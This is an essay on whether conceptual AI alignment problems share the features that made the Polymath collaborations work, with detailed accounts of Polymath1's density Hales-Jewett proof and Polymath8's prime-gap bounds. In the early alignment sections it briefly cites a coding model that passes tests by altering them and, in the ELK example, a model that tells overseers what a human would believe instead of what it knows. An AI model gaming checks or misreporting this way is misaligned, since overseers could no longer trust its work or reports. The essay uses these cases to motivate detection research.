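# Whether conceptual alignment problems share the structure that made Polymath succeed

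## The Polymath analogy and the alignment problems it has been applied to

In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers began Polymath, a series of online collaborations in which anyone may post short contributions towards solving one mathematical problem. The first project produced a new proof of a hard result, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. People in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what humans intend, have since asked whether open groups could work on their problems in the same way. The comparison is not obvious, because Gowers could write down the statement he wanted to prove before anyone else joined, whereas part of the work in alignment is often deciding what the question is.

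### Polymath, agent foundations and ELK

Gowers proposed the idea in a blog post of 27 January 2009, "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?", and opened the first project five days later. The Polymath wiki has entries for sixteen numbered projects up to 2018, and for four smaller ones on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school pupils. A project usually has a *host*, who poses the problem, summarises progress and steers the discussion. The small project of July 2009 is the simplest example. A grasshopper has to make a number of jumps to the right along a line, all of different lengths, but can make them in any order. There are mines on the line, one fewer than there are jumps, and none at the spot where the last jump must end. The task was to prove that some order of jumps avoids every mine, and the participants found five proofs.

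That puzzle has a *target*, a statement of what would count as a solution, fixed before the work begins. It also allows *checkable steps*, partial results that others can verify without relying on the author's judgement. For example, someone can post the proof of a lemma, a small statement on the way to the main one, and a stranger can check it line by line. A lemma is often also a *module*, since others can use its short statement without understanding the proof.

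Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment problem is *conceptual* when part of the work is deciding exactly what the question is. For example, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, want a tool that notices when an AI model has done well for the wrong reasons, such as a coding model that passes every test because it has altered the tests. They call this mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, says that this goal seems sensible in English but that nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. A newcomer could not begin by proving a lemma, because there is no stated theorem that the lemma would help prove.

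At that stage, researchers have a set of *desiderata*, properties that a satisfactory theory or definition must have. For instance, the tool should catch the altered tests but should not flag a solution that is merely unusual. Researchers also have a *framing*, the concepts and assumptions they use to state the problem, and this affects which subproblems seem to matter. A researcher who frames the wish in terms of mechanisms inside the model will want to know why the model succeeds at all, while one who frames it in terms of outward behaviour will want better tests.

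*Agent foundations* is the attempt to find the right mathematical description of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, so that people can make powerful ones safe. Two chess programs could play identical moves even if one searches ahead and evaluates the positions it finds, while the other looks up each position in an impossibly large table. Only the searching program works like an agent on the inside. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the small research group Dovetail, concerns the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure too. Dovetail calls the conjecture "pre-formal", so proving it would first require definitions of agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician in the field, wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and the researcher John Wentworth later described his own version and offered a bounty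 for progress.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. When a burglar tampers with the camera, the model predicts that the footage will look fine, even though it may internally represent that the footage no longer matches the bank. Suppose the developers train the model to answer questions, such as whether the money is still in the vault, by rewarding answers that human judges mark as right. An honest model earns the reward wherever the judges can tell what happened, but so does a model that works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, so the reward alone cannot distinguish the two.

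ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the problem to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. For every training strategy ARC had thought of, its researchers could describe a case where the model would still answer badly, and in early 2022 they offered prizes to outsiders who could propose a better one. ELK is stated more precisely than most conceptual problems, but it was still hard to work on. The visitor who recounts the trip to ARC found that it made sense philosophically but had trouble thinking of concrete experiments to run on current models.

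### How the comparison entered the field

Luke Muehlhauser's *Hack Away at the Edges* (2011) used Polymath to illustrate how people would solve the problem of Friendly AI, an older name for advanced AI that is safe and good for humans. Muehlhauser worked at the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He took his account of Polymath from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. Nobody commented for the first seven hours after Gowers opened his blog to the Polymath problem. Then Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, suggested an easier variant. Jason Dyer, an Arizona high-school teacher, added a thought fifteen minutes later, and Terence Tao, a Fields medalist like Gowers, joined three minutes after that. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that he was confident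 they had solved a harder problem than the one he had set.

Muehlhauser called the episode "a microcosm of how intellectual progress happens". He doubted that smart people would solve Friendly AI by sitting in silence and thinking hard about decision theory and metaethics. If anyone solved it, he wrote, it would be "dozens or hundreds of people hacking away at the tractable edges" of its subproblems, borrowing from one another and doing a lot of boring work.

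Muehlhauser's example only partly supports his moral. He was encouraging readers whose problem might look like "a wrong question" and who did not yet know the right one to ask, whereas Gowers had a precise mathematical question from the first day. The story is evidence that a crowd can move fast on a hard problem that somebody has already stated, but much weaker evidence that a crowd can work out what its problem is.

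In *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser wrote that Friendly AI had no list of open problems comparable to those in physics and mathematics. He recalled that Einstein had read Henri Poincaré's account of three unsolved problems in physics before he dealt with all three in 1905, that mathematicians had solved about half of David Hilbert's 23 problems during the twentieth century, and that Gowers was using a blog to put problems before a crowd. He complained that even people who could work on Friendly AI often lacked a clear picture of what the open problems were and how they interacted. He wanted someone to define each problem with some precision, explain how it related to the others, point readers to existing research and suggest where to go next.

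Readers immediately raised difficulties. One replied that definitions would not be enough, and that someone also had to explain the reasoning that led to each problem so that newcomers could see why it mattered. Another observed that there were several routes to a Friendly AI, each with its own open problems, and asked which route the list assumed. Researchers might design a system of uploads (software copies of human minds) and leave the remaining questions to it, or they might settle the philosophy themselves and write the program from scratch. Muehlhauser answered that he would try to mark which problems applied to which scenario, but admitted that nobody knew which scenario would come about. Any such list depends on a framing, and people who reject the framing will reject some of the items.

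### The argument and the case against it

Neither essay sets out the whole argument. In its full form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Polymath succeeded because its problem had a clear target, checkable lemmas and a shared language, meaning terms that all participants used in the same sense.
2. Conceptual alignment problems have these features, or researchers can give them these features.
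3. So open groups can make progress on conceptual alignment problems.

At most, the argument removes one reason for thinking that open collaboration must fail in alignment. A clear target and checkable lemmas may be necessary but not sufficient for a crowd to succeed, and the Polymath wiki lists several precisely stated problems for which it records no solution.

Checkable steps also help expose work that only looks like research. A commenter on *Hack Away at the Edges* warned that putting money and staff into a seemingly impossible problem, in the hope that work at the edges will add up, may create incentives for "cargo-cult work" that looks like research but has no substance. In mathematics, checking a false lemma usually reveals the error. A field without such checks can grow for years before anyone notices that the pieces do not add up.

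The argument depends heavily on the clause "or researchers can give them these features", and ARC's recent history is some evidence for it. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, one of its researchers attributes most of the organisation's progress in 2025 to a more specific goal. ARC now looks for methods that estimate how a neural network behaves from its internal weights, and that do at least as well as running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's 2026 overview describes this work as "extremely parallelizable". For example, one academic could extend the method to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, while another tries Turing machines. According to the same overview, handling real-world data still requires too much background for ARC to hand it to outsiders yet, and mechanistic anomaly detection still has no conjecture to give them. ARC got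 a clear target by choosing a narrower question, and whether answering it would settle the original question is itself a conceptual problem.

The rival argument is that conceptual alignment problems lack these features and cannot acquire them in time to be useful. On this view, a researcher works within a rough framing until it fails to capture what matters, then changes the concepts, which also changes the question. A subproblem that looked central may therefore no longer matter by the time a volunteer solves it. Progress consists largely of changes in one person's understanding, and a host cannot divide that work among volunteers because the host does not yet know what to ask them for.

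People who work in agent foundations accept part of this. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* states that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria", and that the task is to find definitions which people come to agree capture the relevant properties of AI systems. It attributes this to the field being pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for, but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. This is strong evidence that the problems have no fixed target. It is much weaker evidence that they suit a lone researcher, since other people must at least judge a definition that has to win general agreement.

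People also dispute why Polymath succeeded. In a comment on *Hack Away at the Edges*, a participant in the project objected that it was "mostly sustained by the fame and communal pull of Gowers and Tao". They worked in the same field, so Tao's arrival was not a surprise, and Gowers had written more of the numbered comments than anyone else. When another reader asked whether the mathematical talent of Tao or Gowers had been critical, the participant said yes, and added that later projects had struggled to finish without a particularly strong or famous mathematician at the centre.

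Whether the two men contributed mainly fame or talent matters for alignment. A third commenter suggested that their prestige led everyone to gather in one place, much as one town becomes a trading hub when several would have served. If that was their main contribution, any host the field respects could do the same for an alignment project. But if they supplied much of the mathematics, a clear target and checkable lemmas explain less of the success than the argument assumes, and an alignment project would need people of similar ability at its centre. One participant's recollection is not enough to settle the question, and a count of comments measures activity better than insight.

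### Who works on these problems in 2026

MIRI, long the main home of agent foundations, has largely left technical research. MIRI dates its work on foundational mathematical problems to 2013–2018, when it ran workshops and paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the work would produce results in time. At the end of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough, given the pace of AI. Their stated concern was time, so the closure is little evidence about whether the problems suit collaboration. MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" in its fundraising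 appeal. In autumn 2026 MIRI's updates page mostly covered advocacy and policy work, including a memo on China's statements about AI governance.

Smaller groups carry on the mathematical research. Dovetail has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and in 2025 was looking for roughly four to six people besides its two leaders. In April 2026 it was recruiting again, for a paid ten-week fellowship that required strong mathematical ability but no experience in AI safety (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). Newcomers still need a lot of time to learn the background, whereas a Polymath volunteer with the right training could comment on the first day. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, its leader recalls that participants in an earlier three-month project spent most of the time getting up to speed, leaving too little for research,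 and that essentially the same thing happened with the fellows.

Iliad, a nonprofit for foundational alignment research, runs courses, a fellowship and conferences. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes its plan for a five-day meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, on topics from decision theory to causality. That would be only slightly more people than commented on Gowers's first problem. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution in 2026 to pursue theoretical and empirical approaches to alignment. They aim for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and are investing heavily in automated research. They argue that theory helps there because proofs are a good filter for deciding which automated work is promising, which would make checkable steps as useful for directing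 machines as for directing volunteers.

ARC, which posed ELK, no longer organises its work around it. Paul Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and his *Returning to ARC* describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment. Such a method could be relevant to the example of the burglar and the camera, since it would look for the reasons behind a model's answer. Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10 per cent. He calls the programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

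## How the first Polymath project reached a proof

For the first project, Polymath1, Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved in 1991 with tools from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Gowers wanted the first elementary proof, meaning one that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite objects. The participants found one and published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath, after the theorem's initials.

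### The theorem and a small case

The theorem is about strings of symbols. In the version Gowers set, the symbols are 1, 2 and 3, so there are 3^n strings of length n. A *combinatorial line* is the set of three strings you get from a pattern with at least one wildcard x by replacing every x with the same symbol, first 1, then 2, then 3. For example, the pattern 1x3x gives the line 1131, 1232, 1333.

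The nine strings of length two fit in a 3-by-3 grid, which has seven combinatorial lines. The patterns 1x, 2x and 3x give the rows, x1, x2 and x3 give the columns, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, wins at noughts and crosses but is not a combinatorial line, because its first symbol rises while its second falls.

Someone who wants to choose as many of the nine strings as possible, without choosing a whole line, can choose six:

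```
11   .    13
.    22   23
31   32   .
```

The missing strings are 12, 21 and 33. Every row and column is missing one of them, and the diagonal is missing 33. A line-free set can't have seven strings, because it has to leave out at least one from each of the three rows, and the rows have no strings in common.

For strings of length two, the largest line-free set contains six of the nine strings, or two thirds. Polymath (2010), in *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers*, worked out the largest sizes for longer strings: 18 of the 27 strings of length three, 52 of 81, 150 of 243, and 450 of the 729 strings of length six. The share falls only from 67 per cent to 62 per cent. Even at length 20, the participants could construct a line-free set with slightly more than half of all the strings. According to the theorem, the share nevertheless shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. More exactly,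 for every density δ greater than zero, there is a length beyond which any set with at least δ × 3^n of the strings of length n contains a combinatorial line. The full theorem is the same statement for any number k of symbols.

*A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) shows that for three symbols, a line must appear once the length n reaches a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is some constant times 1/δ². A tower of height four is 65,536, and one of height five has nearly 20,000 digits.

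A second proof of the theorem was worth seeking partly because Furstenberg and Katznelson's proof could not supply a bound of this kind, even in principle. It relied on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without constructing it. The theorem also implies a famous result that Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975: any set that contains a fixed share of the whole numbers up to N must contain as many evenly spaced numbers as one likes, once N is large enough. The connection appears when the symbols are relabelled 0, 1 and 2 and each string is read as a number in base three. The pattern x1 then gives 01, 11 and 21, which are the evenly spaced numbers 1, 4 and 7. Earlier new proofs of Szemerédi's theorem had all been illuminating, so a new proof of a stronger theorem was likely to be worth having.

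### How the proof works

The participants used a strategy called *density increment*. Suppose a set A contains a share δ of all strings but no combinatorial line. They aimed to find a smaller copy of the whole grid in which A's share is larger by an amount that depends only on δ. A has no line there either, so the same argument applies again and gives a still larger share. If the original strings are long enough, repeating the argument eventually pushes A's share above 1, which is impossible, so A must contain a line.

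The smaller copies are *combinatorial subspaces*, which come from patterns with several different wildcards. For example, the pattern xxy gives the nine strings 111, 112, 113, 221, 222, 223, 331, 332 and 333. These behave exactly like the 3-by-3 grid, with x and y as the coordinates. One round of the argument for three symbols goes as follows.

1. Sort the strings into groups according to where their 3s are. A has a reasonable share of at least one group, since otherwise its overall share would be too small. Within that group, strings differ only in where they have 1s and where they have 2s.
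2. Use pairs of strings in A to rule out others. If A contains 113 and 123, it already has two thirds of the line 1x3, so it cannot contain 133. To find out whether such a pair rules out 133, keep the last 3 fixed and change the middle 3, first to a 2 and then to a 1, checking each time whether the result is in A. In general, the outcome of the check with 2s depends only on where the string has its 1s, and the outcome of the check with 1s depends only on where it has its 2s. The excluded strings therefore form a simple, structured set.
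3. Look for the strings of A elsewhere. A misses a structured set of reasonable size, so it must be denser among the remaining strings. They divide into three structured sets, according to which of the two checks they fail, and A has more than its average share of at least one.
4. Cut that structured set into subspaces. Consider a set in which swapping 2s and 3s never affects membership. A strengthened form of Sperner's theorem, the much easier case of two symbols, produces a subspace of 1s and 2s inside the set. Since a 3 is as good as a 2 here, the wildcards can also take the value 3, and the whole three-symbol subspace lies inside the set. Repeating this uses up nearly all of the set.
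5. Choose a subspace on which A has more than its original share. There must be one, again by averaging, and the next round starts there.

The participants adapted this plan from an argument by Miklós Ajtai and Szemerédi about *corners*, triples of points (x, y), (x+d, y) and (x, y+d) in an ordinary square grid. In Polymath's version of the corners argument, each round raises the density by at least δ³/100. Since the density cannot exceed 1, a set that starts with a tenth of the points can go through at most 90,000 rounds.

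Translating the argument from points to strings caused two serious difficulties. Almost all long strings have roughly equal numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s, so A may consist entirely of these strings. Once the proof fixes the positions of the 3s and moves into a subspace, typical strings there have too many 3s, and A may contain almost none of them. The remedy was to weight the strings differently, by first choosing how many 1s, 2s and 3s there will be, with every combination equally likely, and then choosing a random string with those numbers. For strings of length two there are six combinations, so 11 gets a weight of one sixth, while 13 and 31 get one twelfth each.

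The other difficulty came from cutting up the structured sets. Removing a subspace from a set in which 2s and 3s are interchangeable can leave a remainder in which they are not. The participants solved this by dividing the remainder into smaller parts in which 2s and 3s were still interchangeable and treating each part separately.

The change of weights also provides an example of a module. Some steps of the proof work only with the new weights and others only with the ordinary ones, so the participants needed several results for moving between the two. They put these results in one section of the paper, listed the three statements they would use later, and said readers might prefer to take the calculations on trust.

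After proving the three-symbol case, the participants expected the case of four or more symbols to be harder. All four earlier approaches to Szemerédi's theorem had needed significant extra work to go from three evenly spaced numbers to longer sequences. The generalisation turned out to be straightforward, and the participants wrote that they did not fully understand why.

Others soon checked and reworked the result. *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) is an exposition written partly to help its author understand the argument, and *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) is modelled on Polymath's proof but is considerably simpler. As the number of symbols increases, the bound in Polymath's proof grows like the Ackermann function, which is faster than any primitive recursive function. *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) gives a primitive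 recursive bound. None of these mathematicians needed to follow the blog or trust Gowers's judgement.

### What stayed fixed and what changed

Gowers gave the participants a starting point as well as a problem. He had an idea that ran into "a brick wall fairly quickly", though he could not show that it was hopeless. He wrote that it would be great if someone persuaded him it was, because he could then stop thinking about it. The project could therefore succeed either by finding a combinatorial proof for three symbols or by explaining why Gowers's approach was unlikely to produce one. Even by that modest standard, he put the chances of success at "substantially less than 100%".

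According to the Polymath1 wiki, which Michael Nielsen set up about ten days after the project started, the original aim was to explore the approach that Gowers had suggested, but "fairly soon" this became finding any combinatorial argument at all. One discussion thread was about triangle removal, a technique from the study of networks. Others were about quasirandomness (ways in which a set can resemble a random one), possible proof strategies and bounds for short strings, and there was a reading seminar. The wiki also has two outlines of a density-increment argument. According to the remarks beside them, one "ultimately didn't work" and the other seemed to be correct but needed more checking.

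The finished proof used density increments, and Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, described it as different from the approach Gowers had originally proposed. It covered any number of symbols, while Gowers had asked only about three. Ergodic methods, which the participants were trying to avoid, partly inspired the step that cuts structured sets into subspaces. Tim Austin, in turn, took some inspiration from the blog comments and produced a new ergodic proof of the theorem.

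The stated aim widened, from one approach to any approach and from three symbols to any number. But the central theorem stayed the same, and everyone could tell whether a new idea would help to prove it. An alignment researcher who changes framing must often ask whether the original question still makes sense, but a participant who switched from triangle removal to density increments did not have to.

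The participants also had the advantage of knowing that the theorem was true. They might fail to find an elementary proof, but they would not spend six weeks trying to prove something false. Deciding whether a proof is elementary takes a little judgement, since there is no formal definition of a combinatorial proof. This case was easy to judge because the new proof used no ergodic theory and gave explicit bounds, which the old one could not.

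### The rules, and the kind of problem they were for

Gowers published twelve ground rules with his proposal and later expanded them to fifteen. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* reproduced the original twelve with his remarks. Comments had to be short and easy to understand, and half-formed ideas were welcome. Someone who thought two weeks of private work would answer a question had to explain why it looked answerable, instead of doing that work, and see whether the group could answer it sooner. Anyone who could turn a vague idea into a precise proof had to announce this first and write out the details only if others wanted them. Technical work, in Gowers's words, would "mainly be of use if it can be treated as a module". Any resulting paper would appear under a collective pseudonym with a link to the whole discussion.

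Gowers wanted to avoid the usual pattern, in which people disappear for a month and return with ten polished pages. He hoped that every big idea would break down into small ones, so that nobody would have to think all that hard. He thought a large group might have two advantages. Finding the right idea sometimes takes luck, and a larger group has more chances of being lucky. Its members also know different things, so one of them might see at once that a proposed lemma is false, while someone working alone could take weeks to find out. Public comments also addressed the fear of losing credit, because everyone could see who had posted an idea and when, which gave participants a reason to share ideas quickly before somebody else did.

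The rules suited a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as Gowers put it. He wondered whether one, two or three people really were the best number to solve such a problem. Polymath therefore differs from projects that farm out independent pieces of work, such as earlier searches for large prime numbers on thousands of computers. A research programme that is easy to divide among separate teams may benefit from more people without needing anything like Polymath.

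He also distinguished his plan from the n-Category Café, a blog that he called an excellent example of collaborative mathematics. Its contributors were pursuing a research programme, whereas he wanted many people to work on one problem. He thought the method would not suit the most famous problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, because people would be reluctant to share good ideas, or very minor ones, because few people would bother with them. Agent foundations is more like the Café's research programme than Polymath1's single problem, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions.

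Participants followed the rules only loosely. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, studied the project's blog comments and found that the ban on going away to calculate was more a guiding principle than a strict rule. Many comments were longer than Gowers had imagined, and the discussion became something between a conversation and an exchange of written papers. On 24 February Gowers announced "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)", and predicted which number his next comment would have.

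More than twenty comments arrived on an average day, and a blog lists them only chronologically, so participants numbered their comments to let others refer to them. Gowers held polls about whether to divide the discussion, and eventually he and Tao ran parallel threads on their two blogs, each with its own block of comment numbers. When a thread reached about a hundred comments, one of them would summarise it and turn loose ideas into mathematical statements. A newcomer could then start from the latest summary instead of reading everything.

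Barany also saw few opportunities for notation to conflict, although participants often struggled to make the blog display their formulas correctly. Gowers had set out a system of notation in his opening posts, using the conventions of the fields in which he and many of the others already worked. New notation could spread quickly because everyone was building on the same system. Participants shared a language from the start, but partly because people without the right background stayed away. Gowers had admitted at the outset that his choice of problem would exclude many potential participants.

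The format probably affected the mathematics as well. In Barany's account, an idea had a better chance if its author could explain it reasonably well in a comment, and approaches that others could not grasp risked being dropped. He relied on what people wrote, which he read more than half a year later, so he could not see ideas that nobody posted. If he is right, a Polymath discussion favours ideas that build on concepts the readers already have. This did little harm when the concepts came from established combinatorics, but it would be a bigger problem for somebody proposing a new way to define an agent.

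Some of the work could be divided among participants. Tao ran a sub-project to find the largest line-free sets for short strings, which produced the figures 18, 52, 150 and 450. Each length was a separate case, participants could record the best upper and lower bounds in a shared spreadsheet, and a computer could search for good sets. Participants first established the values by computer and later found proofs that did not need one. The main proof, by contrast, needed a group of people reacting to one another's ideas about a single argument.

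### Who did the work

The published counts of participants range from a handful to 39, mainly because they measure different things. The figures in Nielsen's book, 27 people and 800 mathematical comments, cover the 37 days before Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. Ten days after the announcement, Nielsen counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments on Gowers's and Tao's blogs. Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, later analysed 1,228 comments by 39 contributors. The larger totals presumably include comments made after the announcement, when participants were still writing up the proof and working on short strings.

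A few dozen people took part, but fewer made notable mathematical contributions. Nielsen found 23 who did in the timeline on the project's wiki, though he warned that the timeline was an imperfect measure. An even smaller group kept the discussion going throughout. Gowers had expected dozens, but "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

This is large for a mathematical collaboration, but not for an open online project. Nielsen pointed out that Linux and Wikipedia had years to attract people, whereas Polymath1 was nearly over after six weeks. Nielsen also doubted that it could have grown much further in the same form, because conversations become harder to manage as more people join. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), a statistical study of several Polymath projects, found a similar imbalance across the series, with a "hyper-active elite"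 doing 80 per cent of the work.

In *The Polymath Project* (2011), Cranshaw and Kittur examined how the comments related to one another and ranked them by their importance to the final proof. They found that a small percentage of participants had written most of the material, but almost all participants had contributed something highly influential. In *How to build the global mathematics brain* (2011), Aron reported that Gowers and Tao were the most prolific commenters and among the most highly rated, but that people who made only a few comments could also have a large effect. The importance of a contribution did not depend on its author's academic seniority.

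This ranking of comments is the best evidence that the crowd contributed, but it cannot show whether the central group would have found the same ideas a few days later without help. An early remark may also be influential because it led someone else to the difficult step. Gowers valued this kind of help, and described reading the discussion as a "strange random stimulus" that prompted useful lines of thought.

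Jason Dyer, the high-school teacher who posted the second comment, is a good example of what an outsider could do. He told Aron that he could not follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on a simpler puzzle called Fujimura's problem. In this puzzle, each point in a triangular grid represents the numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s in a string. For strings of length two, the six points are (2,0,0), (0,2,0), (0,0,2), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). The three strings of a combinatorial line always correspond to the corners of an upright triangle in this grid, so removing enough points to break every upright triangle leaves a set of strings that contains no line. Removing (0,0,2) and (1,1,0) is enough here, and leaves the six strings in the diagram above.

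Dyer and others had hoped for a closer connection between the puzzle and the main theorem. The participants formulated a "hyper-optimistic" conjecture which, if true for a given number of symbols, would have implied the density Hales–Jewett theorem for that number. They then found a counterexample with four symbols and strings of length two. Polymath still used the puzzle to construct all the large line-free sets for three symbols in the paper on short strings. Aron goes further and credits Dyer with a significant contribution to the final proof. Either way, Dyer could help without being able to prove the theorem because somebody had connected it to a puzzle he could understand.

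The participant who wrote on *Hack Away at the Edges* that the fame of Gowers and Tao had sustained the project thought stories like this gave the wrong impression. As far as he could tell, most contributors who used their names had some advanced training, so he considered it misleading to single out Dyer. Another commenter replied that most of the probability of success may have "flowed through Tao and Gowers" even if they did not make most of the mathematical discoveries. On this view, they got many others to work on the problem, which is what Muehlhauser had been recommending. The participant admitted that he could measure their share of the discoveries only roughly, by counting comments, but he maintained that both men had contributed substantially to the mathematics.

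Cranshaw and Kittur found that Gowers and Tao ranked near the top for the influence of their comments as well as the quantity, so they did more than attract participants. But nearly everyone else made influential comments too. Leadership also mattered in ways that a ranking of ideas would not capture. Cranshaw thought that the pair's status attracted people, because graduate students would rarely have another chance to work with two Fields medalists. Barany found that their frequent assessments helped participants pick out the promising ideas and strongly influenced the direction of the research.

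Tao rejected the idea that a project needs a leading mathematician to moderate it. He thought it only needs someone who will put enough time and effort into organising the discussion and "keeping it coherent". That is plausible for summarising threads and numbering comments, but judging which half-formed idea deserves a week of everyone's attention takes mathematical skill. Gowers and Tao did both jobs in Polymath1 and were there from the first day, so we can't tell from this project alone how much their organising mattered compared with their mathematical judgement.

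## Which later Polymath projects worked and which stalled

Fifteen more numbered projects followed Polymath1, and most did not solve the problem they started with. They used similar rules and drew on the same group of mathematicians, and Gowers or Tao led many of them. Comparing the projects that finished with those that stalled therefore tells us more about which features matter than Polymath1 alone does.

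### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known mathematician at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. According to the twin prime conjecture, infinitely many pairs differ by 2. Before Zhang, nobody had proved any finite limit without assuming another unproved conjecture. He wrote that his figure was not optimal and left lowering it to others.

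The figure comes from patterns of whole numbers. A pattern is *admissible* if, for every prime p, its numbers miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is not, because its numbers leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n+2 and n+4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that if an admissible pattern contains enough numbers, there are infinitely many whole numbers n for which adding n to each number in the pattern gives at least two primes. Those primes cannot be further apart than the first and last numbers in the pattern. Zhang needed patterns of k = 3,500,000 numbers, and he found an admissible one spanning less than 70 million.

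Others could lower the bound by finding a narrower pattern with the same k, showing that a smaller k was enough, or improving Zhang's estimates of how evenly the primes are distributed, which would also allow a smaller k. Most of the bounds below come from *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). The figure of 576 comes from *Strength in numbers* (Ball, 2014), and 252 comes from *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014).

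| Bound | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | May 2013 | Zhang's theorem, with k = 3,500,000 |
| 63,374,611 | May | Mark Lewko replaced one crude estimate, in a passing comment on a website |
| 59,874,594 | May | Tim Trudgian made another cheap adjustment |
| 59,470,640 | 30 May | Scott Morrison found a narrower pattern, with help from a computer |
| 58,885,998 | about 1 June | Tao applied older work on such patterns |
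| 48,112,378 | early June | k fell to 2,947,442 |
| about 390,000 | June | A better choice of function brought k down to 34,429 |
| about 280,000 | June | János Pintz optimised Zhang's constants, giving k = 26,024 |
| below 7,000 | end of June | k fell below 1,000 |
| 4,680 | summer | Better estimates for the primes brought k down to 632 |
| 600 | autumn | James Maynard used a different method |
| 576 | end of November | Polymath improved on Maynard's method |
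| 252 | February 2014 | Further optimisation |
| 246 | spring 2014 | The project's final bound |

Morrison's post drew so many comments that the participants retroactively made it the first post of Polymath8. By mid-June they had formed five groups. Two worked on different estimates of how the primes are distributed, and a third combined these into one. A fourth turned that combined estimate into a value of k, and a fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of k numbers. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. A database stored the narrowest known pattern for each k up to 5,000, so anyone who lowered k into that range could immediately look up the new bound.

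This meant that people could help without understanding the whole proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT joined because finding narrow patterns was a self-contained computing problem, although Zhang's techniques were well outside his field. Wouter Castryck, who worked on the same part, later admitted that he had not understood every detail of the argument, which he found somewhat uncomfortable as a co-author. The first draft of the paper was 163 pages long, compared with 53 for Zhang's, but nobody had to understand all of it during the research.

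Emmanuel Kowalski checked the finished paper line by line, recalculated every numerical constant and found one minor mathematical mistake. The referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper of this length could have serious problems if its authors wrote their sections independently and without strong guidance like Tao's.

The falling bound also served as a public score. Tao had meant to return to a project that could take years, but he shelved it because ten minutes of effort on prime gaps gave him a chance of briefly holding the world record. Whenever he visited another university, people asked him for the latest bound. At the peak there were about fifty comments a day, although Tao estimated that only a dozen or two people were active.

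The project also collected work that might otherwise have been lost. Philippe Michel and three colleagues, including Kowalski, found a simpler and stronger version of one of Zhang's hardest estimates and gave it to Polymath8. Michel thought that without the project they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement and would probably have forgotten it.

Maynard made his advance outside the Polymath project. He read some of the posts while studying Zhang's work but avoided working on anything too close to the project because he did not want to compete with it. He then returned to some ideas from several months earlier and saw how to overcome the obstacle that had stopped him. His method gave a bound of 600 without the new estimates for the primes, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and Polymath's. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions.

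One person working alone had therefore bypassed much of what the group had spent the summer improving. This is the best evidence in the Polymath record that a decisive change of method can come from an individual. But Maynard was still working on the same question, and his result lowered the same number, so everyone could see at once that his method was better. He and the participants agreed to work together on a second phase.

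In that phase, better code and more computing power soon brought the bound from 600 to about 300. The group also tried to improve on the bound of 12 that Maynard had proved by assuming an unproved conjecture about the primes. Lowering it to 8 required raising a measure of the method's efficiency above 2. The participants raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951, where it seemed stuck. After several weeks they stumbled on what they called the "epsilon trick", which raised it to 2.018. They eventually lowered the bound to 6, the limit of this kind of method. A group can evidently find a new idea, at least when it can measure how close it is to its goal.

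### What Polymath5 left behind

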